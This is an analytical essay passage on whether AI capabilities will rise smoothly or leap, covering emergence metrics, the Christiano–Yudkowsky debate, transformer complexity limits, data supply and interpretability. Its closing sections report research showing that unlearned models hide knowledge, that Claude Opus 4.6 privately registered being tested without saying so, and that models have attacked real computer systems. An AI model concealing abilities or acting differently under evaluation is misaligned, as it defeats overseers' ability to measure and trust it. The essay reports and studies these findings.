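The assumption of independent errors is also false, as Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote. They keep it because the resulting curves look like the published ones, but it matters more than that resemblance suggests. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right on average in ten-token answers. If its errors are independent, 35% of its answers will be perfect. If all its errors fall in the same tenth of its answers, 90% will be perfect, and if every answer has exactly one error, none will be. The strict score could therefore rise from 0% to 90% while the token score stayed the same. Something like this might happen when a model learns a general method such as carrying, since it would then get whole sums right or wrong.

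According to the Stanford slides, thresholds are common in mathematics even when the underlying quantities change smoothly. For example, each pair of people in a large group might have the same chance of being acquainted. As that chance rises, the probability that the group contains, say, twenty people who all know each other stays close to zero and then climbs to nearly one within a narrow range. Mathematicians can calculate where this happens, as physicists could for uranium, but nobody can do so for most abilities of language models.

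### Christiano's case for continuity

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bases his argument for smooth progress on how useful AI systems are and what companies do when usefulness is worth money. The argument has little to do with how tests are scored. He published it in a 2018 essay and defended it in September 2021 in a long online exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The argument starts from the claim that someone will build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. In 2021, Christiano used programming as an example. OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that wrote code, and he thought it was still of little practical use. He expected coding assistants to improve gradually until they sped up programming a great deal, well before any AI could transform the world on its own. On this view, a big jump in usefulness happens only if the first version of a technology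 is already very useful, and people usually build a first version before they can make one that good.

Christiano argued that competition should keep the steps small. If a company can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth someone's while to raise half as much and train a system that could transform the world. Large jumps come mainly in fields where little money has been spent. He attributed the success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, to a large laboratory replacing lone programmers. That can't happen again in an industry that has already invested trillions and made the easy gains.

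Competitors can be slow, however. In the same exchange, Christiano predicted that rivals would drive down the prices Nvidia charged for AI chips, which he put at about ten times cost. He admitted that he had bet on this over the previous year and had already lost money relative to holding Nvidia's shares. Yudkowsky pointed to the chipmaker TSMC as another firm that had stayed ahead while others spent billions to catch up.

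Christiano's third reason was that trend lines mostly hold. He was willing to forecast almost anything measurable, including test results and revenue, by extending the existing line, and to bet on the forecast. GPT-3 had not surprised him much. He thought it was more of a surprise for the pessimists, who had said without much argument that the lines were about to bend.

The human brain is the obvious counterexample to smooth progress, because chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but have not developed advanced technology. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build things, and that progress can be smooth on whatever a process optimises and abrupt on everything else. AI companies are optimising for usefulness, so he expected usefulness to rise smoothly.

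Smooth progress can still be extremely fast. Christiano thought that AI would at some point double the speed of AI research, perhaps double it again six months later, and again three months after that. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in one, and even the four-year doubling would be an upheaval. He conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion to a trillion within a year. His view therefore allows for a sudden leap in capability if spending or feedback from AI research drives it, but he would expect people who tracked those factors to foresee it.

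### Smooth causes with abrupt effects

Yudkowsky agreed that there are always precursors, but denied that their effects are proportionate. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was already close to doing so. A chain reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. After 10,000 generations, an average of 0.999 leaves about one neutron for every 22,000 at the start, while an average of 1.001 gives about 22,000 for every one. Yudkowsky thought an AI that can improve itself might cross a similar threshold, and the version just below it would then give no useful warning. He also doubted that weaker systems would have a visible effect on the economy first, because regulation keeps many inventions off the market unless they are good enough to get around it.

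These examples show that a design with 95% of the ingredients can have far less than 95% of the effect, but not that this is usual. Several also involve a new invention, whereas scaling means building more of an existing one. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* presents the main disagreement as whether early human-level AI will be driven by existing systems moving up their improvement curves or by new systems on much steeper ones. Christiano's argument is fairly strong in the first case, since many well-funded companies are scaling similar transformers and can see roughly what the next step costs. It applies less well to an unexpected training method that suddenly gets more out of the same model. Katja Grace, who studies sudden jumps in the history of technology, replied that she usually has in mind one system doing much better than the system before it. She thinks a jump in the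 middle of a training run matters only if it leads to that.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to settle their disagreement with a bet, but found it difficult because both forecast the next few years by extending current trends. Their forecasts did differ on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano gave less than 4%, and later 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. This one result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's revised one by a factor of at least two, which is modest evidence. But extending trends doesn't help much with an ability that has no known trend, and Christiano had said himself that there was little to extrapolate from here, since few people had invested in the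 problem and the benchmarks were poor.

In the comments, Gwern mocked forecasters who could extend the loss curve but say nothing about abilities. Another participant defended the curve, while accepting that it doesn't predict specific abilities, by comparing it to the number of transistors on a chip, which for decades followed an almost straight line on a logarithmic chart. Nobody could have used that line to predict the density at which there would be an iPhone, or at which chips would be cheap enough to replace simple mechanical switches. But a person who took the line seriously would have known that transistors were going to be absurdly cheap and that more inventions of that size were coming. The participant argued that a loss that keeps falling likewise means the next jump will be as surprising as the last.

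This makes the trend line evidence for the other side, although, as with Gwern's own argument, further reductions in loss might come mostly from obscure facts. Either way, a forecaster can't infer smooth abilities from a smooth loss curve without explaining how the two are connected. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the connection for short answers that a computer can mark token by token. Christiano's economic argument covers abilities that companies are already competing to sell, but neither account covers an ability that nobody is testing for or trying to sell.

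## The case that scaling transformers reaches limits first

People who expect jumps and people who expect smooth progress both assume that larger models will keep gaining abilities. Some researchers think the gains will run out before scaling produces a leap. If they are right, further scaling will give companies very expensive models that are only slightly better at what earlier models could already do.

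The best-known of these critics is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (March 2026), Belle and Marcus argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need" and in favour of systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, used to disagree with such critics, and Marcus recalls in an essay for Fortune (2025) that LeCun once mocked the claim that AI was hitting a wall. LeCun still believes in neural networks, but he objects to building them around the prediction of text and wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video.

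The critics' case rests on the transformer's design, the supply of text, and doubts about whether lower loss still brings anything important.

### One pass through a fixed number of layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer question adds work within each layer but doesn't add sequential steps before the model produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer answering in one pass can therefore solve only problems in a fairly small class called TC⁰.

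TC⁰ contains the problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. The circuit is made of AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow with the length of the input, but no faster than some fixed power of that length. The circuit's depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, has to stay the same for inputs of every length.

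The proof replaces the network with such a circuit, piece by piece. It assumes that each number inside the transformer has roughly as many bits as it takes to write down a position in the text, which is 20 bits for a million tokens. Small circuits can do arithmetic on numbers that short. Attention is harder because it averages over all the tokens, and adding that many numbers in a fixed number of steps requires majority gates. Each layer becomes a block of circuit whose depth doesn't depend on input length, so a stack of a hundred blocks also has a fixed depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the many variants theorists have studied since, and essentially all of them stay inside TC⁰ when they answer immediately.

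Many problems that people solve step by step probably lie outside this class. Suppose someone lines up five cups and swaps one pair after another. A person can track where each cup ends up, but a circuit of fixed depth probably can't compute it once the series of swaps is long enough. Such a circuit probably also can't work out everything that follows from a list of facts and if-then rules.

I say "probably" only because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes these problems belong to, though most theorists believe it is.

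The theorem also applies only to inputs that are long enough, and doesn't specify how long that is. Tracking the cups even has a shortcut, which is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A million swaps take 20 rounds, which a model with a hundred layers may well manage. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the if-then rules.

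Companies can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the design processes every token of a passage at once. This parallelism also keeps the computation shallow, and Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any other design that trains as efficiently may share this weakness.

### Writing out the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output. Each token a model writes starts another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use everything written so far. In the cups example, the model can write down the new order after every swap, so no single pass has to handle more than one swap.

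Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. It depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Whether a text has more a's than b's |
| About log n | Little or nothing more | None known |
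| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve | Five cups after n swaps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the class P | What follows from a list of if-then rules |

P is roughly the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on a long tape. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so for each of the machine's steps it writes a token that records the symbol written and the direction of movement. To retrieve the symbol at the machine's current position, attention adds up the moves so far, finds the last time the machine was in that position, and copies what it wrote there. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer can run any program if the number of tokens is unlimited.

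These results show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, and some of the proofs use a simplified form of attention. The steps are also slow because they have to be produced one at a time. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses the alternative of running the same layers several times before producing a token. The proved limit applies to a single pass, so it doesn't constrain a model that can write steps or call other programs.

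### Multiplication since 2023

In 2023, written steps did not seem to help enough in practice. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on logic puzzles, a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and multiplication. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger numbers. The team then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included full working. The team continued one run for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether the model would eventually learn a general method, but it did not.

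Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly matching parts of a problem to parts they had seen before. In multiplication of four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data, 82% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

The TC⁰ theorem can't explain these failures, because transformers can in principle express all of the tasks, as Dziri and colleagues note. The difficulty was in learning them. For multiplication, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traces this difficulty to links between distant digits. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on all eight digits of the original numbers. A model trained in the ordinary way on questions and answers didn't learn these links, but one trained to carry out the steps internally did.

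*Faith and Fate* also makes a more general argument, which LeCun has used in talks since 2023. If mistakes are permanent, even a small chance of error at each step makes a long chain almost certain to fail, as in the 1,000-step job described earlier. LeCun concluded that models which write one token at a time need a fundamental redesign.

But a model can recover from mistakes. Dziri and colleagues include a probability c that a chain that has gone wrong recovers at the next step. In a simple version of their calculation, the chance of being right settles at c/(c + e), where e is the chance of a new mistake at each step. They assumed c was tiny because they were thinking of lucky accidents, but a model that checks its work could have a much higher c. If e is 1% and the model corrects half of its outstanding mistakes at each step, the chance of being right levels off at about 98%, however long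 the chain is.

Later models do far better when they can write at length. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models on calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Models that used little or no reasoning did very poorly at multiplication, and scores improved only with a large number of reasoning tokens. The team told the models not to use a calculator but couldn't rule out that closed models such as GPT-5 had access to one. Reasoning models needed between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single hard calculation, which is very inefficient for something a pocket calculator does instantly.

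Models that answer immediately still fail on small problems. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, found that GPT-5.2 got every product up to 126 × 126 right but answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the correct answer is 10,414. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small open models on products of up to three by four digits, and the models scored between 25% and 61%. The best was a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, which beat a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family. Adding parameters is not the only remedy. Kreitner and colleagues got small models to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly by encoding each number as a single token, and Sato notes that a calculator could remove the limit.

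Marcus (2023) argued in *Math is hard* that no amount of training data would make language models truly understand multiplication. His example was a model with 2 billion parameters that still made errors after training on 50 million arithmetic records. His claim has held up fairly well for models that answer immediately, but it was a badly misleading guide to what people could soon do with a language model.

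### When a limit disappears

A limit that comes from how people train or use a model can disappear quickly, and the result may look just like a leap. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a small-scale case. The experimenters trained transformers on multiplication examples, only some of which included the working. When 10% or 25% of the examples included it, models that always chose the most probable next token skipped the working and got almost every answer wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers then raised their accuracy to 100%.

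The models had not grown, and the ability was not entirely new. In some runs, when models sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the share of answers they got right already roughly matched the share of training examples that showed working. Someone who checked only the most probable answer would have seen an incompetent model become perfect, but drawing many answers from the same model could have shown them that it sometimes multiplied correctly, and they might have guessed what reinforcement learning would do.

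This weakens the architecture argument as a reason to feel safe. If a model fails because it has to answer in one pass, its failures are poor evidence about what it will do when a developer lets it write out its reasoning, gives it a way to check its work, or trains it better. People who know which limit is responsible may foresee the improvement, but it is often unclear which one is responsible until someone removes it.

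### Running out of text

The argument that data limits scaling starts from the scaling laws. In the original Chinchilla formula, the data term adds 0.163 to the loss of a model of any size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Even a model with unlimited parameters, trained on that much text, would have a loss of about 1.85, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

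There may not be enough text for many such halvings. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing was around 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would be training on datasets of about that size between 2026 and 2032. Meta had already used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. Using the whole stock would be a twentyfold increase, enough to halve the data term once but not twice. Developers can train on the same text several times, but the model learns less from each repetition.

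LeCun argues that text leaves out much of the common sense people learn from the physical world. A small child takes in a huge amount of information through sight and touch, and learns that unsupported objects fall and that a cup can hide a ball. People rarely write such things down because everyone knows them. On this view, a model trained on everything ever published could still lack the common sense of a four-year-old.

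Developers can partly work around the shortage of human-written text. In mathematics and programming, a model can produce millions of attempts and a computer can pick out the ones that work, which creates new training data without more human writing. Developers can also change the mix of training text. A fixed formula for loss on ordinary web pages can't be used to predict how much better a model would get at mathematics if a larger share of its training text were mathematical. The data argument is therefore strongest for abilities that have few examples in text and are hard to check automatically, such as good judgement about a political negotiation.

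### Does lower loss still buy anything important?

The most careful argument that scaling might not produce a leap in capability comes from nostalgebraist, a blogger who had spent years running GPT models and reading their output. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist accepted most of the case for scaling: loss would keep falling, it might fall to the level set by the true randomness of text, and a perfect predictor would have a large fraction of human abilities. But nostalgebraist doubted that models would become smarter fast enough to matter. If the important abilities appear only with the last small reduction in loss, reaching them could take an impossible amount of computation.

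Gwern cited the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as evidence that the gains would come soon enough. nostalgebraist thought this improvement was mostly "de-noising", meaning that the larger model did more reliably what the smaller one could already do some of the time. For example, when GPT-2 was given a list of American presidents, its top ten predictions for the next name often included the right one even when its first prediction was wrong. On most tasks in OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task.

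One reason to expect this is that training tends to improve a model's worst skills first. Under the loss formula, raising the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss by 0.69, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers it by only 0.01. nostalgebraist expected each skill to appear early in a poor form and then improve slowly, with failures becoming rarer but no more sensible. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, for example, Dumbledore dies and later appears in the hospital wing. nostalgebraist predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal", and that they would achieve little through abstract reasoning.

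nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed the draft when it came out in November 2021. An added note mentions early BIG-Bench results in which performance on two tasks improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. In the comments, another writer, janus, made a more damaging point: on tasks with many steps, removing small errors can turn failure into success. nostalgebraist replied that this argument was new to them. So even if scaling only "de-noises" old abilities, it could still produce a leap in the tasks models can complete.

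### The ceiling after 2026

The slow fall in pretraining loss from 2023 to 2025 seemed to support the critics, but results from 2026 are much harder to reconcile with a low limit. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Sato notes that GPT-5.2 can write complex fluid simulations, although the same model wrongly says that 11000 contains an odd number of ones.

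Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He stressed that Alpöge had guided the models for months and that they could not have done it alone, so the result did not mean that general human-level AI had arrived. That is a fair point about autonomy, but if the models can help an expert prove the Riemann hypothesis, any limit on their capability is very high.

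Marcus has argued similarly before. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander observed in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus granted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He may have been right, but a forecaster needs to know which tasks models will fail at next year, and can't learn that from a prediction about an underlying problem.

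Critics still have a strong case for a narrower claim, that new methods produced much of the progress and larger pretraining runs alone would not have been enough. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a summary of a 2026 interview, Marcus says that AI companies have quietly added symbolic methods to their products, including Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A proof checker such as Lean is certainly symbolic. If "scaling" means only more parameters, text and computation for next-token prediction, the successes of 2026 don't refute him.

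Scale may still have mattered, because reinforcement learning can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes produces one. A larger pretrained model might solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, which gives training a success to reinforce, while a smaller one might never solve it. Scale and new methods could therefore produce a leap together that neither would have produced alone, and a scaling law for pretraining would not predict it.

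Another version of the argument is that success in some fields may not spread to others. After OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October, Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that they might be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where computers can check the answers. OpenAI had said too little about its procedure for outsiders to tell which. Progress of the second kind could still bring leaps in mathematics and programming, but leave models much weaker at work that nobody knows how to mark.

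## What follows from not knowing why the models work

OpenAI could have told outsiders more about how it got its mathematical results, but even its own researchers learn what a new model can do by training and testing it. Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's large training runs "are experiments". Their results sometimes surprise the researchers and get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

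Some people conclude from admissions like this that a leap could come at any moment, because nobody understands the models. Others conclude that people who understand so little shouldn't predict a leap. To judge either conclusion, we need to know what exactly nobody understands and how that affects a forecast.

### The known and the unknown parts

Engineers know a transformer's architecture completely, because they wrote it. They also know the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, and they can look up any parameter in the finished model. Each artificial neuron only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. People lack an account of how billions of these operations add up to, say, a correct translation. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, calls this "creation without understanding" and admits that the phrase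 exaggerates a little. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes its research, Anthropic's interpretability team writes of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Following the training step by step doesn't help much. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one starting parameter by about one ten-billionth altered the finished network as much as redrawing all the starting parameters, and compares this to the weather, where tiny differences also grow. But training runs that start from different random numbers usually end with nearly the same loss, so this sensitivity affects the details of a network much more than its average performance.

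A separate puzzle is why the models generalise, or do well on examples they haven't seen. According to classical statistics, a model with too many parameters should fit the accidents of its training data and do badly on anything new, like a wiggly line that passes through every dot on a chart but misses the next one. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) describes how Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found in 2018 that some models' errors fall as the models grow, then rise as the textbooks predict, then fall again. Five years later, Alicia Curth's team at Cambridge argued that the second fall is an illusion created by using the number of parameters to measure a model's complexity. Curth thinks classical statistics may work perfectly well with a better measure.

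Even if Curth is right, the old statistics describe a model's average error and can't be used to predict which abilities it will pick up from its training text. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, gave MIT Technology Review the example of a model that learns to solve mathematical problems in English, reads some French literature, and can then solve mathematical problems in French. Barak also said that it is hard to explain, even afterwards, why an ability appeared when it did. This makes it unlikely that existing theory could predict new abilities.

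In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI still had no satisfactory theory of generalisation and seemed unlikely to develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI. If that is right, researchers may not have a theory that could help them foresee a leap in capability until after it has happened.

### How much of a network people can read

Interpretability researchers look inside a trained network to work out what it computes. For years they thought individual neurons were mostly unreadable. In one image-recognition network, for example, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with fewer neurons than concepts packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, in more or less arbitrary combinations. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts.

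Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped to establish that view and now rejects it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that most neurons have a job a person can recognise. In an early audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. He estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Many jobs that look unrelated are linked by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

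Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds. Among the critics, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% conflict less than they appear to, because a person can understand the individual parts of a model and still be unable to work out what they do together.

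The combinations also get bigger as models grow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, found that a model needs only a small share of its neurons for any one token. The test switched off the weaker neurons in a single Qwen model and measured how much the loss rose. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated it on 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, a full explanation of one prediction would involve far more neurons in a large model than in a small one.

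Two of the leading interpretability teams have stopped making complete understanding their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced this in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. These changes make it less likely that anyone will have a full account of a leading model before the next few models arrive. They don't show that full understanding is impossible, since Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency, such as the need to investigate why models have attacked real computer systems.

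Even a full account of why the models work might not help with forecasting. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers at Anthropic hoped in 2021 that studying the insides of models might let people anticipate problems in models nobody had built yet. Most work since then has explained existing networks. Cammarata's work on image networks comes closer to what a forecaster needs, because he trained versions of one design across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. If language models change with size in the same way, their concepts get finer gradually. Forecasters still wouldn't know how fine the concepts have to be before a model can do a new job, although in some small networks researchers have found internal measures that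 start to change before the scores do.

### Wider in both directions

The argument that the models might leap in capability because we don't know why they work is sound as a claim about what is possible. Without a theory that rules out a leap at the next step, nobody can be certain that it won't happen.

The argument "We don't know why the models work, so they might leap in capability" doesn't show that a leap is probable. The same premise supports "they might stall" equally well, so it can't make either outcome more likely than the other.

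Suppose a forecaster expects the best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by 10 points over the next year, and expresses the uncertainty as a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3 points. These numbers are made up. A leap would be a gain of more than 19 points, which is three standard deviations above the forecast and almost the whole distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A stall would be a gain of less than 1 point. Then somebody persuades the forecaster that nobody understands these systems, and the forecaster doubles the standard deviation to 6:

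| Gain over the year | Chance with a standard deviation of 3 | Chance with a standard deviation of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 point (a stall) | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 1 to 7 points | 16% | 24% |
| 7 to 13 points | 68% | 38% |
| 13 to 19 points | 16% | 24% |
| More than 19 points (a leap) | 0.1% | 6.7% |

Once we admit that we don't know why the models work, our estimates of the chance of a leap and the chance of a stall both rise about 50-fold. People who say that this ignorance is a reason to take a leap seriously are right about that, but the best single guess is still a gain of around 10 points.

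The premise also doesn't determine how much to widen the forecast. Raising the standard deviation by half makes the chance of a leap 2.3%, and tripling it makes the chance 16%. Someone who argues only from ignorance can get either number, but never one above 50%, because half of the distribution always stays below the central forecast.

A forecaster needs evidence that shifts the forecast or makes it lopsided to judge a leap more likely than a stall. Suppose the forecaster learns that developers are about to spend far more on computation than expected, and raises the central estimate from 10 points to 13 while keeping the standard deviation at 3. The chance of a leap rises to 2.3%, and a stall becomes almost impossible. That conclusion rests on information about spending and would be just as reasonable if people fully understood the models.

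### Carlini's error bars

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, took roughly this position in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), a week before he joined Anthropic. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if language models could beat human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. He also wouldn't be surprised if models in five years were better and cheaper only in ordinary ways. He expected something in between, but thought it was a mistake to rule out either extreme.

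His own record is part of the case. Between about 2018 and 2021 he regarded language models as toys, and kept that opinion through GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM. He was fairly certain that predicting the next token could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. When it produced more, he stopped trusting his sense of its limits.

Carlini's main argument against confidently predicting a ceiling compares AI to reaching the moon. A person can build taller and taller towers, then switch to a hot-air balloon and get much higher, but physical laws explain why neither will ever get there. Carlini knows of no such law for language models, only a series of things that people were sure the models couldn't do. He lists four: learning from very few examples, producing work better than the training data, reasoning more than a fixed number of steps ahead, and creating new knowledge. By his account, models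 could already do the first three to some extent. They have since done the fourth as well, with the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

But Carlini also expected some obstacle to slow progress eventually, though he said he had no idea what it would be. Engineers who scale up a technology by many orders of magnitude usually meet problems they didn't foresee. For example, nobody could have packed a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, and computers kept improving only because somebody invented the transistor. He also pointed to GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's newest model, which he thought was only slightly better than GPT-4 on almost every test. He wrote that reinforcement learning might turn out to give only a one-time improvement.

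It did not, and the time since March 2025 looks much more like the fast end of Carlini's range than the slow end. But a range this wide would have fitted almost anything, which is a real drawback of wide error bars. In the table above, the more uncertain forecaster gives the middle outcome only a 38% chance, and will look worse than a confident rival in most ordinary years. Wide error bars are right only if extreme years happen about as often as the forecast implies, and a single year can't show whether they do.

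Carlini suggests that anyone who believes in a fundamental limit should name a specific line in advance and agree to change their mind if a model crosses it. People who expect a leap would benefit from doing the same. They could name an ability, a date and a size of improvement, and agree to consider a leap less likely if the improvement hasn't happened by then.

### Extending a trend without a theory

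A critic might say that a forecaster with a long record of steady progress to work from doesn't need to know what happens inside a network, just as people predicted the tides from tables of past tides for centuries before Newton explained them.

The companies grew out of this kind of reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, some of the company's founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter, and guessed that the total computation used in training mattered most. Computation for the largest models was then growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 several of these founders turned the idea into formulas. Pachocki says that OpenAI reached a similar conclusion around 2017, after larger scale consistently improved results in several projects, and sought much more computation than it had planned to use. Both groups correctly expected more computation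 to produce better models, though neither could explain why it did.

A trend can justify narrower error bars even when nobody knows the mechanism behind it. Carlini suspects that once somebody has shown a trend over six orders of magnitude and expects it to last for another three, the burden of proof may fall on people who think it will break. Forecasts of loss have held up fairly well.

But a narrower forecast makes both a stall and a leap less likely, so this objection doesn't favour either side. A trend also helps predict only what somebody has measured. Anthropic's founders could extrapolate overall performance, but that trend gave them no way to foresee that a model would do better when asked to write out its reasoning.

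Trends can also stop for reasons that have nothing to do with the mechanism behind them. Carlini's example is NASA, which put people on the moon eleven years after its founding. Its share of the US federal budget rose from 0.1% in 1958 to about 1% in 1961 and about 4% in 1965. A reasonable person in the mid-1960s might have expected a base on the moon and people on Mars. Instead the share fell by half within about five years and never recovered, and nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. The engineers understood their rockets extremely well, but they couldn't have calculated how long voters would pay for them.

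AI companies can sell what they build, which NASA mostly couldn't, so their funding seems less likely to collapse. Still, a forecaster who extends a trend has to know what has been driving it. For language models, that includes money, chips and electricity, which people can track without understanding how the models work.

### Abilities that tests miss

The models' opacity may also hide their strengths more than their weaknesses. If a model solves a new problem that it can't have memorised, it has the ability to solve it. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have used a poor prompt, given it no tools or allowed it too little time to reason. A careful test therefore sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but nobody can find the upper bound by looking inside the model.

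In 2021, Anthropic researchers wrote that creators and users "routinely discover model capabilities" years after training (quoted by testingthewaters). Reasoning is the most important case since then. Pachocki dates OpenAI's confidence in reasoning models to a project in mid-2023, and describes the method as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". Training made the ability far more reliable, but on this account much of it was already in the pretrained models. An outsider who judged those models by their ordinary answers would have badly underestimated what developers could soon get them to do.

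Direct evidence also shows that a model can fail a test of knowledge it still has. Developers sometimes train a model further to make it forget dangerous information, such as how to attack computer systems. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had gone through such "unlearning". Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A tester who saw only the low scores would have believed it was gone. But these models were trained specifically to score badly, so the finding doesn't show that ordinary models have a lot of hidden knowledge.

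A model might also behave differently because it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They trained one copy of a model to describe the original's internal activity in words, and another copy to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. The reconstruction works only if the descriptions carry information about the activity. Some descriptions indicated that Claude thought it was being tested and hadn't said so. This doesn't mean that Claude held anything back, but if a model did, testers who rely on its written reasoning could miss it.

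Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Pachocki reports that better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they don't write anything out, and Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Scores can also overstate what a model can do. It may have seen the questions during training. Pachocki also says that current methods generally produce faster gains in abilities that are easy to measure than in those that aren't. A model's results in mathematics and programming can therefore make it look more capable than it would be at running a hospital department. Tests probably understate the best a model can do on a particular task and overstate how well it would do across a whole job.

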